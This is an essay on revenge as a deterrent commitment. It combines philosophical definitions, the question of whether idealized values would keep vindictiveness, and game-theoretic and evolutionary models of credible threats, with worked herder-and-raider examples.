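# Revenge as a deterrent commitment, and whether a fully reflective person would keep it

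## What revenge is and what it means to idealize a person's values

Revenge is harm done by or for a wronged person to the one held responsible, because of the wrong. Philosophers, game theorists and evolutionary psychologists have found it puzzling because it cannot undo the wrong, and it often takes the avenger's time or money or puts her in danger. One explanation is that people are less likely to harm someone known for retaliating, which would make a desire for revenge useful. This doesn't settle whether a person who understood all this and had unlimited time to think it over would still want revenge.

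In an imagined case, a militia commander has a woman's brother killed. She raises her own force, defeats him after ten years of fighting, and now holds him in a cell. His men have scattered, a stroke has left him unable to walk, and nobody will follow him again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes a similar convict, a rapist whom illness has made harmless. The judge could send him to a tropical island on condition that he regularly puts on prison clothes for the camera, so that the films continue to discourage would-be offenders. Many people still feel some reason to punish him more harshly than that. The woman could likewise let the commander live quietly abroad and release convincing films of a harsh imprisonment, so she does not need his suffering as a warning to others. If she has all the facts and years to think, does she punish him?

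### What counts as revenge

Philosophers disagree about how to define revenge. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, found that some reserve the word for disproportionate retaliation, others for acts in cold blood, and others for acts with a malicious motive. He proposes a broader definition, in which revenge is a deliberate injury to another person out of resentment at an injury that person did to the avenger, or to someone whose injury the avenger resents. The brother's death falls under the last clause.

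Stainton's *Revenge* (2006) breaks the act into four elements: an agent, a recipient, the harm the agent believes the recipient did to him, and the harm he means to do in return. The agent must act because of the earlier harm and hold the recipient responsible for it. Someone who hits whoever is nearest is only venting his anger. Stainton also separates repaying a harm from repaying a wrong. A convict who accepts that his judge sentenced him fairly may still want to hurt the judge, but he has no wrong to repay. Usage varies on whether hurting the judge would be revenge. What matters for the commander is the narrower sense, in which the avenger believes that someone has wronged him.

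On Stainton's account, a person who retaliates for something the target did not do has sought revenge but failed to get it. Suppose a man burns his neighbour's car because he wrongly believes the neighbour burned his. Even if the neighbour did steal the man's lawnmower, the man has not got revenge, because the theft was not his reason for burning the car.

An avenger also wants to be the one who inflicts the harm. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagined that the man who murdered our father or brother dies of a fever, or is executed for some other crime. The news might soothe our hatred, but it would not fully gratify our resentment, because we want him to suffer "by our means, and upon account of that particular injury". In *Hello. My Name is Inigo Montoya*, MacLachlan sets out and disputes the philosopher Trudy Govier's account of revenge, whose three elements are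 the intention to harm, the target's actual suffering and the avenger's own agency. A broken arm, an expensive parking ticket or an illness that she did not cause will not satisfy the would-be avenger, even if it does more damage than she had planned. In an example from Stainton, a man is so absorbed in his plans to kill his uncle that he hits and kills a pedestrian with his car, and the pedestrian turns out to be the uncle. He has killed the person he meant to kill, and his wish to kill him was part of the cause, but he has not had his revenge. So if the commander's stroke had killed him in his bed, the woman would have lost something she wanted.

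Philosophers disagree about whether the offender must know who is hurting him and why. MacLachlan thinks he must. In her example, Leah casts the deciding vote in a closed committee against a project that matters to Mateo, a colleague who has bullied her for years. Mateo will never learn how she voted, and he sees no link between his bullying and his bad luck. MacLachlan calls this retaliation rather than revenge, because an avenger wants the offender to understand that she is making him suffer for what he did to her. Rosebury reports that Thomas Hobbes went further and held that revenge cannot aim at an enemy's death, because the dead cannot acknowledge anything. Stainton finds the requirement too strong. He thinks a man could take revenge by secretly raising his enemy's risk of hepatitis, though he grants that in the best cases the recipient sees the connection. MacLachlan's condition seems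 to describe what many avengers want better than it describes what the word "revenge" means. It still matters in the prisoner's case, because a woman who mainly wants the commander to understand what he did may settle for less than one who wants him to suffer.

### Retribution, spite, self-defence and deterrence

Retribution is punishment that someone imposes because he thinks the offender deserves it. The punisher needs no personal tie to the victim, so a judge who never met the brother can want retribution against the commander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines retributive justice as the view that wrongdoers deserve proportionate punishment, that it is good in itself if a legitimate punisher gives it to them, and that nobody may punish the innocent or punish the guilty out of proportion. Stainton, largely following Robert Nozick, lists further differences between retribution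 and revenge. Retribution commits the punisher to treating like cases alike and keeping the penalty in proportion, while an avenger may do neither. Revenge ideally brings enjoyment, while retribution brings at most satisfaction at seeing justice done. Some retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, whatever the cause, so for them Smith's fever might be enough.

*The Enduring Pertinence of the Basic Principle of Retribution* starts from the view that there is no principled contrast between retribution and revenge, and that drawing one serves an ideological purpose by making retribution look enlightened and revenge primitive. The two motives do mix. The woman may believe that the commander deserves prison and also want to be the one who puts him there. But we can separate these wishes by asking whether she would be content if a foreign court with no interest in her brother tried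 the commander and gave him exactly what he deserved. A pure retributivist would be content, while an avenger would feel that the court had taken something from her.

Spite, in Rosebury's sense, is vindictive pleasure in another's suffering. Nozick made such pleasure part of the definition of revenge, and Govier, on MacLachlan's reading, comes close to doing so. Rosebury's counterexample is a murdered child's mother who wants only to end the killer's existence, takes no pleasure in doing it and is indifferent to what he feels. MacLachlan points out that satisfaction can also take the form of relief, closure or a sense of duty done. Smith describes spite without revenge. A man may hate someone who has never injured him and be glad to hear of that person's accidental death, yet be horrified at the thought of having contributed to it. Revenge and spite often occur together, but each seems possible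 without the other.

Self-defence is harm that stops an attack under way or about to begin. It gives the woman no reason to harm the commander, who cannot attack anyone.

Deterrence is harder to distinguish from revenge, because the same act can serve both purposes. To deter is to prevent harm by making would-be offenders expect to suffer for it. This may stop the offender from trying again or an onlooker from trying for the first time. Stainton holds that someone who harms an offender only to stop him from repeating the offence is practising deterrence, not revenge. His example is a hot-blooded player of "tit for tat", the strategy in repeated games of cooperating with a partner who cooperates and answering each defection with a defection. The player relishes the prospect of defectors suffering. Stainton argues that he is still not seeking revenge if he punishes them because the strategy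 gives the best long-run results, since revenge depends on his reason for acting rather than on what he feels.

Revenge can deter people even when the avenger doesn't intend it to. Smith thought that satisfying resentment ordinarily also corrects the offender and sets an example to the public. For revenge to deter, though, people must expect the avenger to retaliate even when she no longer benefits from it. The commitment problem is how to make them expect this.

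A person desires something instrumentally when she wants it for what it will bring about, and intrinsically when she wants it for its own sake. Since one punishment can satisfy both kinds of desire, an observer usually cannot tell from the act alone which one motivated the punisher. The staged films separate the two desires, because they deter onlookers but leave the commander unharmed. A woman who wanted punishment only for its deterrent effect would have no reason to turn them down. In a passage that Rosebury quotes, Hobbes dismissed revenge without regard to "profit to come" as "tending to no end", reasoning that an end always lies in the future. But for someone who wants her enemy's punishment for its own sake, the punishment is itself a future end.

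### Idealization

Idealizing a person's values means asking what she would want if she had full information, consistent values and time to reflect. Her present wishes are the starting point, and each condition may change them in a different way.

Learning more facts can remove her reason to punish without changing her values. If she learns that the commander never gave the order, she is in the same position as the man with the burned car, and presumably she will want to find whoever did give it. Other facts concern how revenge would affect her. According to MacLachlan, Govier observes that revenge often feels hollow once taken, because a beaten enemy is less formidable and defeating him is less cathartic. An avenger who expected peace of mind would want to know that beforehand.

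Consistency matters because people have conflicting wishes. The woman may believe that no victim should take more revenge than the wrong warrants, yet also want the commander to suffer for as long as he lives. To be consistent, she has to revise or give up one of these, but the need for consistency doesn't determine which.

Anger cools with time, and other thoughts come in. When Rosebury considered the case of a man who raped and murdered a woman and drowned her three small children, he wanted the man obliterated from the universe and did not care whether this happened by due process of law. When he then thought of a legal process, his reactions shifted, and he began to weigh deterrence, reform and the need to keep the man from doing further harm. This is one philosopher's report about a crime against strangers, and a victim's sister might well react otherwise. But it shows that a vindictive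 wish can depend on what else a person is thinking about.

Idealization starts from what a person already cares about and corrects her mistakes. None of its steps adds kindness, so a cruel wish that rests on no mistake may survive. A desire is "reflectively stable" if the person would still endorse it after these corrections. Theories of idealization differ over which corrections to allow, so whether a desire for revenge is reflectively stable may depend on the theory.

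Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, applied the idea in 2004 by proposing "extrapolated volition" as a goal for a powerful AI. A person's extrapolated volition is, roughly, what she would want if she knew more and had thought longer and more clearly. "Coherent" extrapolated volition, or CEV, combines the extrapolated wishes of many people.

### Four possible results for a vindictive person

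The woman may drop revenge altogether. MacLachlan describes how this could happen to Leah. Thinking back on her vote, Leah remembers junior colleagues whom Mateo also hurt and whom she failed to defend. She thinks of worse bullies than Mateo, of the ten years he has spent unfairly stuck in the same post, and of times when she was cruel herself. She begins to wonder who she is to inflict this on him. MacLachlan claims more generally that an avenger has to look at her own suffering in isolation, so a wider view weakens her wish for revenge. If that were true of everyone, full information would tend to end revenge. But MacLachlan makes Leah's doubts depend on her being conscientious, and much depends on that condition, because a vindictive person might take in every one of these facts and be unmoved.

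If she keeps revenge as a means, she will punish wherever punishing prevents enough harm. She will send the commander abroad and release the films, since his pain would bring her nothing more. But she may think that her safety depends on following a rule of always retaliating, and decision theorists disagree about whether such a rule gives her a reason to retaliate when the single act gains nothing.

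She may instead keep the desire for revenge as an end in itself. She understands that the commander is harmless and that the films would deter just as well, but she turns them down because she wants him to suffer at her hands for what he did to her brother. Her desire doesn't rest on a factual mistake that anyone could correct. It need not override all her other desires, and she might still give up revenge for a peace treaty and regret having to do so.

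Revenge may also survive in a limited form. To ask whether revenge is wrong in itself, Govier imagines an act that is non-violent, free of obsession, proportionate and aimed only at the real wrongdoer. She condemns even that because, she argues, the avenger uses another person's suffering for her own satisfaction. A reflective avenger could disagree and keep revenge in this limited form. The woman might confront the commander with her brother's name, keep him in the cell for a fixed term and then let him go. She would still want the punishment for its own sake, but at some point she would have had enough.

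Two vindictive people need not end in the same place, and one person may forgive a thief and not a murderer.

What most people would want after reflection matters little to their enemies, because courts, the fear of counter-revenge and death limit how far they can take revenge. A ruler whom nobody could remove would face fewer of these limits, and what she wanted after reflection could determine how her enemies lived for as long as she held power. If punishment were only a means to her, they would be safe once they were harmless and others had been deterred. If she wanted their suffering as an end and set no limit to it, nothing they did or endured would end it. The web essays *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* and *many individual cevs are probably quite bad* take opposite sides on how much to fear the idealized values of individuals, including bad rulers.

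## How a taste for revenge makes a threat believable

Suppose a raider can take goods worth 10 from a herder who lives far from any court. If he does, she can track him down and strike back. She would lose another 4 by doing so, and he would lose 25. She warns him that she will retaliate. If he believed her, he would leave her alone, because the raid would make him 15 worse off than staying at home.

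To find out whether the raider should believe the herder, game theorists use backward induction, which means working out what the last person to act would do and then reasoning back to the beginning. The herder acts last, after her goods are gone. Striking back would raise her total loss from 10 to 14, so a herder who cares only about her own losses lets the matter drop. The raider can work this out too, so he ignores her threat and takes the goods. This is the simplest form of the commitment problem. If he had believed the threat, it would have saved her 10, and she would never have had to strike and lose another 4.

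In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) reserved the word "threat" for cases like the herder's, in which someone declares that he will do what he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser has reason to call them anyway. Schelling suggested calling this a warning, and it only has to inform the trespasser. The herder's threat is harder to make believable, because the raider knows that she will want to back out. Once he has raided her, the threat has no deterrent value left, and Schelling observed that both sides then have an interest in undoing the commitment.

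Schelling's remedies involve giving up the choice in advance, or changing what one will want when the time comes to choose. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves it to the other driver to avoid a collision. Someone visibly carrying explosives may be safer if any assault would set them off than if he controls them himself. A threatener can hand the decision to an agent whose pay depends on carrying out the threat, or give the power to punish to sadists. He can also pretend to want revenge so badly that he would accept the damage to himself, though Schelling thought this option "most readily available to the truly revengeful".

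### Wanting the punishment for its own sake

The economists Jack Hirshleifer, in *On the Emotions as Guarantors of Threats and Promises* (1987), and Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), built theories of the emotions in which anger makes a threat believable. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank’s Passions Within Reason*, explains that in Frank's theory anger moves people to punish a cheat however much they harm themselves by doing so, while guilt keeps them from cheating even when a dispassionate calculation favours it.

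The result changes if the herder has a taste for revenge that makes the raider's suffering worth 6 to her. After a raid, striking back loses her 4 and gains her 6, so she strikes. The raider foresees this and stays at home, so she keeps her goods and never has to strike. But the 6 is only satisfaction and doesn't replace any goods she loses. If he raids her by mistake, she still ends up 14 poorer.

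Her threat is believable only if she wants revenge for its own sake. If she wanted to hurt raiders only to discourage them, and nobody else was watching, her reason for hurting this one would disappear once he had raided her, and he would know that. She doesn't have to realize that her anger protects her.

Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as strategic signals*, object that Frank's theory rests on a bad model of choice. They read him, especially in his later revisions, as accepting a version of the philosopher David Gauthier's "constrained maximization", on which rational people adopt a policy of keeping agreements even when breaking one would benefit them. They say critics have demolished that idea. But the herder in the example doesn't need it, because her anger changes what she wants, and at the last step she does what she then most wants to do. An anger that simply overpowered her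 judgement would commit her too. Gauthier's idea matters only for a herder who calmly prefers to stay at home but goes after the raider because she had resolved to, and whether that is rational is a separate question.

On Frank's account, the raider stays away because of the herder's character, and her announcement can at most help him learn what she is like. *Credible Threats* (2025) gives announcements a larger role. In its theory, a communicated threat interacts with people's beliefs and emotions, and can dramatically change their behaviour in settings where the standard analysis predicts no effect.

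### When cool calculation is enough

A herder with no taste for revenge may still strike back if raiders are likely to return. Suppose that after each season there is a probability d of another one. Suppose also that one strike would frighten raiders off for good, but that if she lets a single raid pass, they will come every season. She would then lose 10d/(1 − d) in future goods on average by letting the raid pass, and 4 by striking, so she does better to strike whenever d is above 2/7. If d is 1/2, for example, she would lose 10 on average by doing nothing, which is more than the 4 she would lose by striking.

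Schelling described this as pledging one's reputation. The threatener carries out a threat to make later threats believable. In his example, an insurance company can threaten to sue over a car accident more convincingly than a private driver can, because everyone sees that it will have later accidents to deal with. Such a pledge works only if the dealings continue and others learn what happened. Schelling also advised dividing a large threat into a series of small ones. The threatener then has an obvious reason to punish the first few offences, because doing so shows that later ones will be punished too.

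Reputation is a weaker reason to carry out a threat if everyone knows when the dealings will end. Reinhard Selten showed this in *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978). A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If one opens, the chain earns more in that town by sharing the market than by starting a price war, which would hurt both sides. The chain's apparent reason to fight the first few rivals is to scare off the rest. In the twentieth town no later rivals remain, so the chain will share. The rival there knows this whatever happened in the nineteenth town, so fighting in the nineteenth gains nothing either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the logic but admitted that he would still fight in the chain's place.

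Two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, replied in 1982 that the rivals need only suspect, with some small probability, that the chain fights regardless of profit. A calculating chain then has a reason to fight early on, because sharing the market even once would show the remaining rivals that it is calculating. It stops pretending only near the end. So when the end is known, the calculating chain's threat depends on the possibility that a chain in its position really wants to fight.

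Friedman and Singh (2004), in *Vengefulness Evolves in Small Groups*, doubt that this kind of calculation explains why people take revenge. People take revenge on strangers they will never meet again, when any future benefit is too small to justify the loss. They also often let off a culprit who apologizes sincerely, although a calculating punisher would still have reason to teach the culprit a lesson. Anger explains both more easily, since a stranger can provoke it and an apology can calm it.

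### How well the raider has to read the herder

A taste for revenge protects a herder only if raiders can tell that she has it. Suppose some herders would avenge a raid and others wouldn't, and a raider correctly judges which kind a herder is with probability a. He raids the herders he thinks wouldn't take revenge and leaves the others alone.

A non-avenger loses 10 whenever he reads her correctly, so on average she loses 10a. He raids an avenger only when he misreads her, which happens with probability 1 − a, but then she loses her goods and also pays for the strike. Her average loss is 14(1 − a). The avenger does better when

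14(1 − a) < 10a, that is, when a > 14/24 = 7/12, or about 0.58.

If the raider is only guessing, a is 0.5. The non-avenger then loses 5 on average and the avenger 7, so vengefulness is a disadvantage. If a is 0.9, the non-avenger loses 9 and the avenger 1.4. Vengefulness is an advantage even if the raider is right only six times in ten. The more the avenger loses by striking back, the more accurate the raider has to be. If striking back took 10 from her instead of 4, he would have to be right more than two times in three, and if it took nothing, anything better than guessing would be enough.

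The raider's own loss of 25 doesn't appear in this threshold, but it affects whether his rule makes sense for him. If a herder will strike back with probability p, raiding her brings him 10 − 25p on average, so he should raid whenever he puts p below 0.4. His estimate of p should depend on how common avengers are as well as on how this herder looks. Suppose a is 0.9. If fewer than about 7% of herders are avengers, most of those who look vengeful are non-avengers he has misread, and he does best to raid everyone. Avengers then lose 14 each and non-avengers only 10, so a few avengers can't spread on their own. If more than about 86% are avengers, even the harmless-looking herders are too great a risk, and he does best to raid nobody, which makes non-avengers exactly as safe as avengers.

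### Models in which preferences evolve

In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way of studying such tastes called the indirect evolutionary approach. *Smart Transformations* (Galeazzi and Franke, 2015) sets out the standard version. Each player chooses whatever best satisfies her own preferences, but the objective payoffs of the game determine how well she does and so how fast her type spreads. The herder's 6 of satisfaction therefore counts when she decides what to do but not when her success is measured. A preference spreads only if people who have it end up with at least as much as everyone else.

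In a large population, a taste for revenge brings no advantage if preferences are hidden. Raiders can't treat avengers differently, so an avenger is raided as often as her neighbour and also bears the losses from striking back, as she does when a is 0.5. Galeazzi and Franke quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Arthur Robson as concluding that with unobservable preferences the indirect approach "leads to no new results". In their own simulations, Galeazzi and Franke had players meet in thousands of randomly generated games without seeing each other's preferences. Among players who always guarded against the worst case, those who wanted to come out ahead of the other player earned less than the other types, whichever type they faced. That preference is closer to spite than to revenge, because it doesn't depend on what the other player has done, but it illustrates how little a hostile preference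 is worth when others can't observe it.

As an exception, Friedman and Singh cite work by Steffen Huck and Jörg Oechssler showing that vengeance can survive in small groups, where an avenger may hurt her rivals more than she hurts herself.

In *Equilibrium vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2009) studied the intermediate case, in which people see each other's temperaments imperfectly. In their game, the first player decides whether to trust the second. If she doesn't, both get 0. If she does and he cooperates, both get 1. If he betrays her, he gets 2 and she gets −1. If she couldn't punish him, he would betray her, so she doesn't trust him and both get 0 instead of 1.

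She can then punish him. Taking h from him lowers her own payoff by ch, where c is her loss per unit of harm, and gives her a satisfaction of v ln h. The parameter v measures how vengeful she is, and the logarithm means that each further unit of harm pleases her less. She continues until the extra satisfaction per unit of harm, v/h, falls to c. By then she has taken v/c from him and lost v herself. A man who betrays her therefore expects 2 − v/c instead of 2, so he does better to cooperate if v is greater than c. If he knows this about her, she can safely trust him.

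Friedman and Singh added two kinds of error. People sometimes do what they didn't intend, as when a man means to cooperate but oversleeps, and the second player sometimes misjudges the first player's temperament. In their numerical example, actions go wrong 5% of the time and judgements 10%. The avenger loses half a unit for each unit of harm he inflicts, and the vengeful players have v = 2, so they take 4 units from anyone who betrays them.

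When vengeful players make up between 0.2% and 13.6% of the population, there is an equilibrium in which second players cooperate only with those who look vengeful. Vengeful players then get an average payoff of 0.418 and the others −0.036, so the vengeful share grows. Once it passes 75%, second players cooperate with everybody. The unvengeful then do better, at 0.855 against 0.760, because they get the same cooperation without the losses that come from punishing accidental betrayals, and their share grows.

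Friedman and Singh found two long-run equilibria across a wide range of error rates and losses from taking revenge. In one, nobody is vengeful and nobody trusts anyone except by accident. In the other, vengeful and unvengeful people live side by side, do equally well, and benefit from trust. A population of only avengers doesn't last, because unvengeful people can share the protection without the losses from taking revenge.

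This doesn't explain how a population gets from the first equilibrium to the second. A slightly vengeful person loses by taking revenge but deters nobody, so selection pushes a small taste for revenge back towards zero. In their 2004 paper, Friedman and Singh called this the threshold problem and looked for the answer in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly. In such a group, a man who betrays someone also puts future cooperation at risk. δ measures how much that future matters to him, allowing for delay and for the chance that it never comes. If his partner isn't vengeful at all, he cooperates when δ is above 1/2. If she is somewhat vengeful, he cooperates when δ is above (c − v)/(2c − v), which is lower. With c at 0.5 and v at 0.25, it is 1/3. Inside a small group, then, even mild vengefulness gets a few more people to cooperate. The avenger also loses less by taking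 revenge, because she can just tell the others, who then stop working with the culprit.

Repeated dealings can also support cooperation without vengefulness. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) simulated pairs of players who adjusted their strategies as they played. When both players cared only about their own payoffs, about 6% of pairs in one version of the game ended up cooperating. When one player instead cared about the pair's total payoff and about equal payoffs, most pairs did. Selection favoured these aims over selfishness when players' aims changed more slowly than their strategies, and favoured selfishness when both changed at a similar pace. Revenge may therefore matter most between people who meet only once, because one person's fairness then has no time to change how the other behaves.

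### Threats that nobody has to carry out

The philosopher Brian Skyrms argued in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that selection can preserve a threat that someone who chooses the best act at each moment would never carry out. In his example, two players divide a cake. The first demands either half or nearly all of it, and the second accepts or rejects the demand. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. A player who chooses the best act at each moment accepts even the greedy demand, because a sliver of cake is better than none.

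Skyrms let strategies multiply according to how well they did. From some starting points, the population settled into a mixture in which everyone demands half, but some people reject greedy demands and others accept anything. Once greedy demands have died out, nobody has to reject one, so the two strategies earn the same and selection does not remove the threat. The herders are in a similar position when avengers are so common that the raider stays at home.

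The same process can preserve a pointless threat. From other starting points, Skyrms's population kept some people who made greedy demands and rejected fair ones. They would have lost cake by rejecting fair demands, but nobody made fair demands any more. The survival of a retaliatory habit is therefore weak evidence that the habit benefits anyone. Mistakes limit this kind of survival, because if somebody occasionally makes the demand that triggers the refusal, the person who refuses loses out.

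### People who only look vengeful

A herder who looked vengeful but wasn't would do better than either kind considered so far. If she looks exactly like an avenger, the raider picks her with probability 1 − a, and she then loses 10 but doesn't retaliate. With a at 0.9, she loses 1 on average, compared with 1.4 for the avenger and 9 for the ordinary non-avenger. Her advantage over the avenger is 4(1 − a), which is positive if the raider ever makes a mistake, so such mimics should become more common. When fewer than 40% of the herders who look vengeful would retaliate, the raider gains by ignoring appearances, and the avengers do worse than anyone else.

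Friedman and Singh compare the mimics to butterflies. Monarchs eat toxic milkweed, and birds learn to avoid their bright markings. Where Monarchs are common, the Viceroy has evolved nearly the same markings, they say, without the burden of a toxic diet. Once Viceroys are common, it is worthwhile for hungry birds to taste the butterflies and spit out the bad ones. Both species can persist if a Monarch survives being spat out. A raider who steals one goat to see what happens is testing his victim much as the birds do, and an avenger may be able to withstand that test.

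People also fake the kind of emotion that makes a threat believable. Collins, in *Emotions*, quotes Richard Nixon's "Madman Theory", his plan to make the North Vietnamese believe that he might do anything to end the war. Frank argues, however, that strong emotions are hard to fake because they show in the face and voice in ways people don't fully control.

*The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* reports an experiment that tested part of that answer. People decided how much money to offer a partner while watching a film clip of an angry or neutral face. A written threat accompanied the clip and demanded either an even split or 70% of the money. The larger demand was less believable, since a partner who turned down a decent offer would lose money. People offered more in response to that demand when the face was angry. This shows that people take an angry face as a sign that someone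 will carry out a threat. For the theory to hold, they must also be right, and the experiment doesn't show that. If anyone could put on the face at will, people would eventually learn to ignore it. *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor* (Reed and DeScioli, 2017) builds on the game theory of threats and promises and treats both smiles and scowls as credible messages.

*Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models how the ability to deceive evolves together with preferences. Each player has a set of preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Sophistication itself lowers a player's fitness, but it gives her some chance of deceiving anyone less sophisticated. If she succeeds, she sees her opponent's preferences and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. If she fails, each sees the other's preferences.

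They found that, leaving aside games with special coincidences in the payoffs, only outcomes with the highest total payoff can be stable. For games in which a player can hold an opponent below what both would get by cooperating, they also found the condition for stability, which is that the gain from cheating must be smaller than the effective cost of deception. They define this as the cost of extra sophistication divided by the chance that it fools the least sophisticated opponent, using the level of sophistication that makes the ratio lowest. Suppose that cheating a cooperator brings an extra 1, and that the only level worth considering costs 0.3 and works half the time. Deception then gains 0.5 on average, which is more than it costs, so cooperation breaks down. If that level cost 0.6, deception would cost more than it gained, and cooperation would hold.

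By the same reasoning, in the herders' case with a at 0.9, avengers do at least as well as mimics if keeping up an avenger's appearance lowers a mimic's payoff by more than 0.4, while avengers have that appearance without any loss. Whether real faces and voices meet a condition like this is an empirical question that a model can't settle.

Friedman and Singh think that groups help make vengefulness hard to fake. Neighbours who deal with each other every week soon learn who retaliates. Outsiders know only the group's reputation, so a member can benefit from it among strangers without ever retaliating. To prevent this, Friedman and Singh suggest, groups share a standard for how vengeful a person ought to be, and someone who falls short loses status and with it her pick of land, home sites and marriage partners. People may still fall somewhat short of the standard. Groups can also use signals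 that are painful to fake, such as tattoos, or punish outsiders who copy their dress. Friedman and Singh still described mimicry as an open problem in 2009 for large populations without such groups.

### Two avengers, and mistakes

Suppose the raider, who has so far accepted his punishment, is vengeful too and regards the herder's strike as a wrong against him. If the striker loses 4 and the target loses 25 with each blow, then after his raid for goods worth 10, her revenge and his reply, she is down 39 and he is down 19. One more blow from her brings her losses to 43 and his to 44, each more than four times what the goods were worth.

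If she knows in advance that the raider hits back, she expects to lose at least 29 by taking revenge, instead of 4. That is more than the 6 that revenge is worth to her, so she won't retaliate, and he can rob her safely. A vengeful disposition therefore protects a thief as well as an owner, and when both have one, the more vengeful of the two has the advantage.

Collins illustrates the advantage with the game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. The best reply to a driver who never swerves is to swerve, but two drivers who never swerve will crash. Schelling saw the same danger in any threat. If each side commits itself before learning of the other's commitment, both end up doing things neither wanted. He added that people who recognize this risk may decide not to commit themselves. That is harder for someone whose commitment comes from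 her temper, because she can't put it aside when she meets someone with the same temper.

Avengers also make mistakes about who wronged them and whether the harm was intentional. In Friedman and Singh's example, where almost everyone is vengeful, the whole difference between the avengers' earnings and the others' comes from punishing accidents. Blaming the wrong person also weakens deterrence. Suppose that after a raid the herder strikes a neighbour seven times in ten if he is guilty and three times in ten if he is innocent. Raiding her then raises his chance of losing 25 by only four in ten, an expected loss of 10, which equals his gain from the raid. If she is any less accurate, he profits from raiding her, however fierce she is.

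Schelling held that a threat is too large to deter only if its size makes it hard to believe, since nobody has to carry out a threat that succeeds. This is true only if nobody makes a mistake. A herder who burned down a raider's house with his family inside might suffer fewer raids than one who just took back her goats, but she would eventually burn down the house of someone who hadn't raided her.

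## Revenge as an evolved deterrent, and whether it deters

The models show how a taste for revenge could spread, but not whether it did so in human evolution. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak (2013) argue in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* that it did. They think people have a "revenge system", a set of mental processes that natural selection favoured because retaliation deterred harm. Deterrence would then be the function of revenge, meaning the effect selection favoured it for, whatever an avenger wants.

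McCullough and colleagues also put this function into their definition, so retaliation counts as revenge only if it comes from a mechanism that evolved to deter. Under that definition, no one could discover that revenge evolved for another reason. The ordinary meaning, harm done because of a wrong, is better because it leaves deterrence as a hypothesis about why people take revenge.

### How retaliation could change an offender's behaviour

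People can often gain by robbing, injuring or cheating someone, or by harming her children and allies. She is safer if she can make this unprofitable for them. McCullough and colleagues describe what she has to change as their "welfare tradeoff ratio", the weight each of them gives her interests compared with his own. The term comes from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby and his co-workers.

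If a raider's ratio towards a herder is w, he will take a benefit b that causes her a loss c whenever b is greater than wc. With w at 1, he counts her losses as heavily as his own gains. At 1/2, he will make her lose up to 2 in order to gain 1. At 0 he ignores her losses, and below 0 he will accept a loss himself to hurt her. A raider who does 100 worth of damage to her barn to get a goat worth 10 therefore shows that his ratio towards her is below 1/10.

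On this theory, a victim is angry less about the loss than about how little regard the other person seems to have for her. She compares the ratio his act implies with the ratio she expected from someone in his position. Parents put up with constant demands from small children because they don't expect much consideration from them, and nobody resents a stranger for not handing over his wallet. An accident gives no evidence of the ratio, so it should cause less anger than the same damage done on purpose.

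McCullough and colleagues distinguish two such ratios. The "intrinsic" ratio reflects a person's stake in someone else's welfare, such as a child's or a close friend's, and it guides him even when the other person will never find out what he did. The "monitored" ratio reflects what the other person could do to him, or for him, if she found out. Someone who is polite to a colleague he fears but speaks badly of her in private has a high monitored ratio towards her and a low intrinsic one.

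Revenge acts on the monitored ratio, the weight the raider gives the herder's welfare when she can detect and punish what he does. It doesn't make him care about her, but it may make him more cautious about harming her. For that, he must remember what happened, connect her retaliation with his own act and conclude that she tends to hit back. If he puts it down to a passing mood, she has gone to the effort and risk of retaliating without deterring him.

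Onlookers can learn the same lesson, but they also have to work out why she struck and whether what they have in mind is similar enough to provoke her. The theory also covers people who withhold a benefit. A hunter who keeps all his meat may share it next time if his neighbours made him suffer for it.

### When forgiving is worth more

An avenger who strikes a friend risks a counter-attack and may also lose the future benefits of the friendship. McCullough and colleagues therefore propose a second system, for forgiveness, which holds back revenge when the relationship is worth keeping.

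Suppose the herder loses 4 by striking a raider but prevents later raids in which she would have lost 10. Against a stranger, she gains 6 overall. But if the raider is a cousin whose help with her flock will be worth 20 to her over the years, and there is an even chance that he would stop helping if she struck him, she loses another 10 on average, for an average net loss of 4.

In this theory, a victim forgives by trying to raise the offender's intrinsic ratio without hurting him. She lets him know that he harmed her and that they can still get along if he doesn't do it again. A weak man who lets a strong one rob him because resisting would be worse hasn't forgiven the robber in this sense. A victim can also avoid the offender, which makes sense when she has little to gain from either revenge or continuing the relationship.

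The choice between revenge and forgiveness therefore depends on estimates of how likely the offender is to do it again and how much the relationship is still worth. This predicts that people will want less revenge against someone who apologizes convincingly, pays compensation or can no longer hurt them, and less against relatives and close friends. They will want more when others are watching, when no police will help them, and when they are strong enough to survive retaliation.

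Much of the evidence that McCullough and colleagues collect fits the view that revenge evolved as a deterrent. In one of McCullough's studies, people who saw more value in a relationship forgave the other person faster over the 100 days after an injury. This held after the researchers controlled for closeness, the pain of the injury and any apology. When two men argue in the street, a third person's presence doubles the chance that the argument turns violent, although some laboratory studies find that an audience has no effect on punishment. Women get angry as easily as men but are about half a standard deviation less physically aggressive, as one would expect if they risk more in a fight.

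McCullough and colleagues also make a prediction that could easily fail. Genetic differences account for roughly 30–40% of the variation in how vengeful people say they are. If the genes matter mainly because they make some people stronger, that share should be considerably smaller among people of equal strength.

Other predictions are harder to test. For example, the desire for revenge on a harmless prisoner should weaken if nobody is watching, but McCullough and colleagues can also explain a result where it doesn't. Our ancestors may have dealt mostly with the same few neighbours, so a desire for revenge that evolved among them can arise where it is useless, as when a driver rages at a stranger he will never meet again. This is plausible, but it means that almost any result can count in the theory's favour. To test the theory, a researcher would have to say beforehand which signs of harmlessness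 should calm an avenger and which should not.

### Older and simpler explanations

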